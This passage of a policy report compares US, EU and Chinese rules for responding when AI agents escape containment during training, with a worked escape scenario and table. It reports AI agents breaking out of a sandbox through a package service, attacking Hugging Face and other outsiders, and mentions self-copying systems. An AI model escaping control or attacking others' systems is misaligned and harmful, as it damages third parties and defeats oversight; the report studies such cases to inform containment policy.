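Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a federal bill on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require companies to keep the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off its users and shut it down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order such a step after determining that a covered incident had occurred. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime. Disobeying an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

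The bill fits released products much better than training. It covers companies that offer the technology to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. An unreleased prototype has no customers or revenue, so its developer could argue that the bill does not apply to the prototype. The definition of an incident also excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the Hugging Face attack happened during a structured test. The bill lets Homeland Security widen the definitions of company and technology by rule, but not the definition of an incident.

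Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) reports concerns that the bill is a knee-jerk reaction to a single incident. But the posted text is date-stamped July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, so its drafters had evidently started earlier. That may explain why the text fits the attack so poorly. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute told Reason it was very unlikely that the government could use such a law quickly against an intrusion. He has a point, because officials would first have to establish that an incident had occurred, and OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to work out that its agents were responsible.

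Another House bill, the FRONTIER Act, covers developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. As introduced, it would have barred states from imposing new requirements for risk transparency, audits and incident reports. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), one of the bill's sponsors announced a revision in November that would leave stricter state laws in force, but she had not released the full text.

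On September 29, President Trump and representatives of OpenAI, SpaceX, Meta, Anthropic, Nvidia and Google signed a White House accord on "super intelligence". CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* describes it as a statement of principles that commits the companies to "robust internal controls". The accord is voluntary, so a company that broke it would face embarrassment at most, unless it also broke a law.

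In early December the accord remained voluntary and the United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law. Both bills will lapse if they do not pass before the current Congress ends in early January. The next Congress may be more receptive. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Crowell & Moring found support in both parties for kill switches and binding risk frameworks, though the firm warned that divided government makes the outcome uncertain. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) suggests that states may move faster. Newsom has already signed an executive order calling for research into a kill switch for rogue agents.

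### China's emergency system

China has included AI incidents in the emergency system it already uses for earthquakes, industrial accidents and epidemics. Zhang and colleagues explain that the country's Emergency Response Law divides the work into four phases: preventing and preparing for emergencies, monitoring for early signs of one, limiting harm and rescuing people once it begins, and rebuilding afterwards. In February 2025, the new National Emergency Response Plan listed AI security among the hazards that need monitoring and prevention.

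A national standards committee, TC260, applied the four phases to generative AI services in guidelines issued that September. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four severity levels, and recommend automatic, real-time monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs. Such guidelines are not binding, but binding rules from 2023 require services that could influence public opinion to register and pass a security assessment before release.

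Zhang and colleagues argue that these assessments mostly address harmful content and ordinary security problems, and propose adding catastrophic risk. A Chinese developer would have to keep a frontier safety policy and pass tests for dangerous capabilities before a model could enter the registry. In the policy, the developer would state in advance which dangerous capabilities it will test for and what safeguards it will apply at each threshold. The policy would be part of the prevention phase, and the tests would be part of the monitoring phase.

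The proposal would not require China to build a new institution, because its regulators could add a condition to an existing registry that has the power to refuse registration. Chinese agencies can also act quickly. In March 2026, soon after an open-source AI agent called OpenClaw became popular, they moved to restrict its use in state-owned companies and government offices.

However, the registry applies when a company wants to offer a model to the public, and an escape during training would happen before then. Zhang and colleagues do want testing throughout development, and suggest that computing providers monitor their clusters for signs of an AI system copying itself. They compare their approach to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes, and acknowledge that response and recovery need other measures. Voluntary compliance is a poor guide to how well their approach would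 work. Three Chinese companies promised at an international summit in Seoul in 2024 to publish safety frameworks, and none had done so. Several companies elsewhere had not published theirs either, which seems a good argument for making the requirement binding.

### One escape under each rule

A single case makes the differences between these approaches easier to see. Suppose agents running an unreleased model escape during reinforcement learning and break into another company's computers. They do $5 million of damage and hurt nobody. The model's training has already used more than 10²⁶ operations, and its developer earns over $500 million a year. The last four rows of the table describe kinds of rules that lawmakers could write in various ways.

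| Rule | Plan in advance | Order to stop | Report | Permission to restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US agencies' voluntary practices | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended, from the developer's own managers |
| California SB 53 | Required | Only if the company's framework promises one | Doubtful | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Required, if the model has a link to New York | Only if the company's framework promises one | Doubtful | No |
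| EU AI Act and code | Expected of companies that follow the code | Unlikely before the model reaches the market | Within 5 days under the code, if the breach is serious | No |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | A shutdown capability, probably for released models only | Doubtful | Doubtful | No |
| Mandatory audit | Checked, if another rule requires one | No | Only to the extent that auditors share findings | No |
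| Safety case before a run | Yes | Yes, if the case sets conditions for stopping | If the law adds one | Yes, if the law requires acceptance of a revised case |
| Prior approval | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Liability | Only as an incentive | A court could order one | No | A court could set conditions |

None of the laws would clearly have required the developer to get an outsider's permission before restarting. This may be the most important gap in the table, given what followed OpenAI's restart on July 7.

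Voluntary measures are the quickest to adopt. KTVU reports that the legislators behind the California, New York and Illinois laws called in September for a safety pact among AI companies, with independent verification, because they expected AI to advance faster than government could act. California can also give some voluntary guidance legal force. Its Office of Emergency Services can designate federal guidance on incident reporting as a substitute for SB 53's rules if the guidance is at least as strict. A developer that chose to follow the guidance would then break state law by failing to meet it.

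A reporting law costs little and helps people outside the developer, who may need to fix the same flaw in their own systems or replace stolen passwords. For training facilities, the law should require a report whenever an AI agent crosses the site's outer boundary, even if no one is hurt. Near misses could go into a confidential monthly summary.

Mandatory audits would address the problem of companies describing controls they do not have. An auditor who tested the sandboxes in June could have found the route out through the package service, and one who read the staff's notes could have found that nobody was clearly responsible for stopping the run. But the auditor would have had to visit in the right month and would have needed a way to make the company act on the findings.

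OpenAI proposed on September 28, 2026 that developers prepare safety cases before training runs. The developer, who knows the system best, would have to explain why the run is safe, and the regulator would not need to write a technical rule for every kind of model. The UK adopted this approach for offshore oil after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Operators must submit a safety case, and the regulator must accept it before an installation can operate. For AI, the case could state that the sandbox has no route to the internet and that the run must stop if anyone finds one. If the model escaped, the case would have been wrong, and the developer would have to revise it before restarting.

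A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft that had a safety case caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing 14 people. An official review found that the people who prepared the case had assumed the aircraft was safe and missed the danger that destroyed it. An AI developer with a deadline could easily make the same mistake. If the developer also judges its own safety case, the case adds little to the internal sign-off that the voluntary practices already recommend.

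Prior approval, as with a nuclear license, leaves the decision to someone who does not lose money when the run stops. Regulators could approve a facility for models up to a stated level of danger, then require new approval for a more dangerous model or after an escape. They could not approve every experiment at a company that launches tens of thousands of AI agents. Similarly, US laboratories must register with the government before possessing the most dangerous pathogens and toxins, accept inspections, and report any theft, loss or release.

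Liability law can be enforced without a new regulator or a forecast of how a model will escape. California sued OpenAI on November 16 over the Hugging Face attack, alleging public nuisance and breaches of the state's Unfair Competition Law. Neither claim depends on whether the model had been released. Attorney General Rob Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because the company chose to test dangerous models in a flawed environment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. No court has ruled on either position yet.

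Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the state is seeking $2,500 per violation and an order requiring OpenAI to install monitoring and secure its test environments. Bonta counts 80 known incidents. If each were one violation, the penalty would be $200,000. Even if each of the 700 agents in the Hugging Face attack counted as a violation, it would be $1.75 million. The order would therefore matter much more than the money, but it would come many months after the attack. Liability works best for moderate accidents, because a company cannot pay for a catastrophe that costs more than it owns.

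### Cost, secrecy and expertise

Industry groups objected to the cost of SB 53 before it passed. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, complained that the bill would make developers prepare for "hypothetical risks" instead of demonstrable harms. That concern was reasonable in September 2025, but the incidents of 2026 made it a much weaker objection to containment rules.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association estimates that replacing state AI laws with a national standard would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from assumed faster AI adoption. The estimate covers state AI laws in general, so it is of very little use for judging what an emergency plan would cost a handful of companies. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, quotes the association's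 president, Matt Schruers, who argues that conflicting rules fall hardest on small businesses. This is a better argument, but it is weaker for laws whose main duties begin at $500 million in revenue. A large developer could also handle differing deadlines by building its reporting around the shortest one.

Thierer thinks that companies would meet a legal standard and then stop competing on safety, which he calls "a sort of false baseline of safety". This could well happen with a checklist. It is less likely if the rule requires a result, such as a stop within 15 minutes in an unannounced drill, and regulators tighten the requirement as drills improve.

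SB 53 partly addresses companies' need for secrecy. It lets them remove trade secrets and security details from published documents, provided they explain the redactions where they safely can and keep the full text for five years. It also exempts incident reports from public-records requests. But warnings may not reach other developers who need them. The state can pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but the law does not list other developers. They would see only anonymized summaries once a year, starting in 2027. If two companies used the same vulnerable software and agents escaped at one, the other might not learn of the problem until its own agents escaped.

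The doubt about regulators' expertise is more serious. California's reports go to an office that handles wildfires and earthquakes, and New York's go to a department that supervises banks and insurers. They can receive a report and alert other agencies, but they would struggle to judge whether a sandbox is safe. New York will at least charge large developers for administering their disclosures. The UK AI Security Institute has shown that a government can recruit people able to test frontier models, although its own agents attacked outsiders in July. Prior approval would need a body at least as capable as the institute, and until one exists, a license might mostly give the public false confidence.

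### Relocation and thresholds that age

A strict rule could push developers to train elsewhere, but the risk depends on whether the rule applies to models or facilities. The EU regulates models placed on its market, so a company cannot avoid the rules by building its cluster in another country. However, the rules do not cover a model that the company never sells in Europe. A facility license would cover every model on the site, released or not, but would not apply to sites in other countries.

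New York's law would not cover a company that trained an unreleased model in Tennessee with staff in California until the model had some link to New York. Moving a large cluster abroad is harder than moving it to another state, because it needs about as much electricity as a city and uses chips that the United States restricts for export to some countries. Companies can redirect new sites more easily than existing ones, so any relocation caused by a strict national license would probably happen slowly. An agreement among the few countries able to host such clusters would reduce the incentive to move, but none exists.

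Computing thresholds have the opposite weakness, because they stay fixed as training methods improve. Suppose that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. A model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years, far below the threshold in California and New York and barely above the one in the EU. The Kill Switch bill instead covers systems whose training would use over $100 million of computing. As computing gets cheaper, larger and larger models would fall below that limit.

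SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year from 2027, though the department can only recommend changes. The European Commission can designate a model below the computing threshold if its capabilities are comparable to those of models above it. Capability is more relevant to emergency planning than computing power, but it has to be measured by tests, which the developer usually runs. A computing threshold is still useful as a backstop because a company can estimate how much computing a training run will use before it begins, when there is no model to test.
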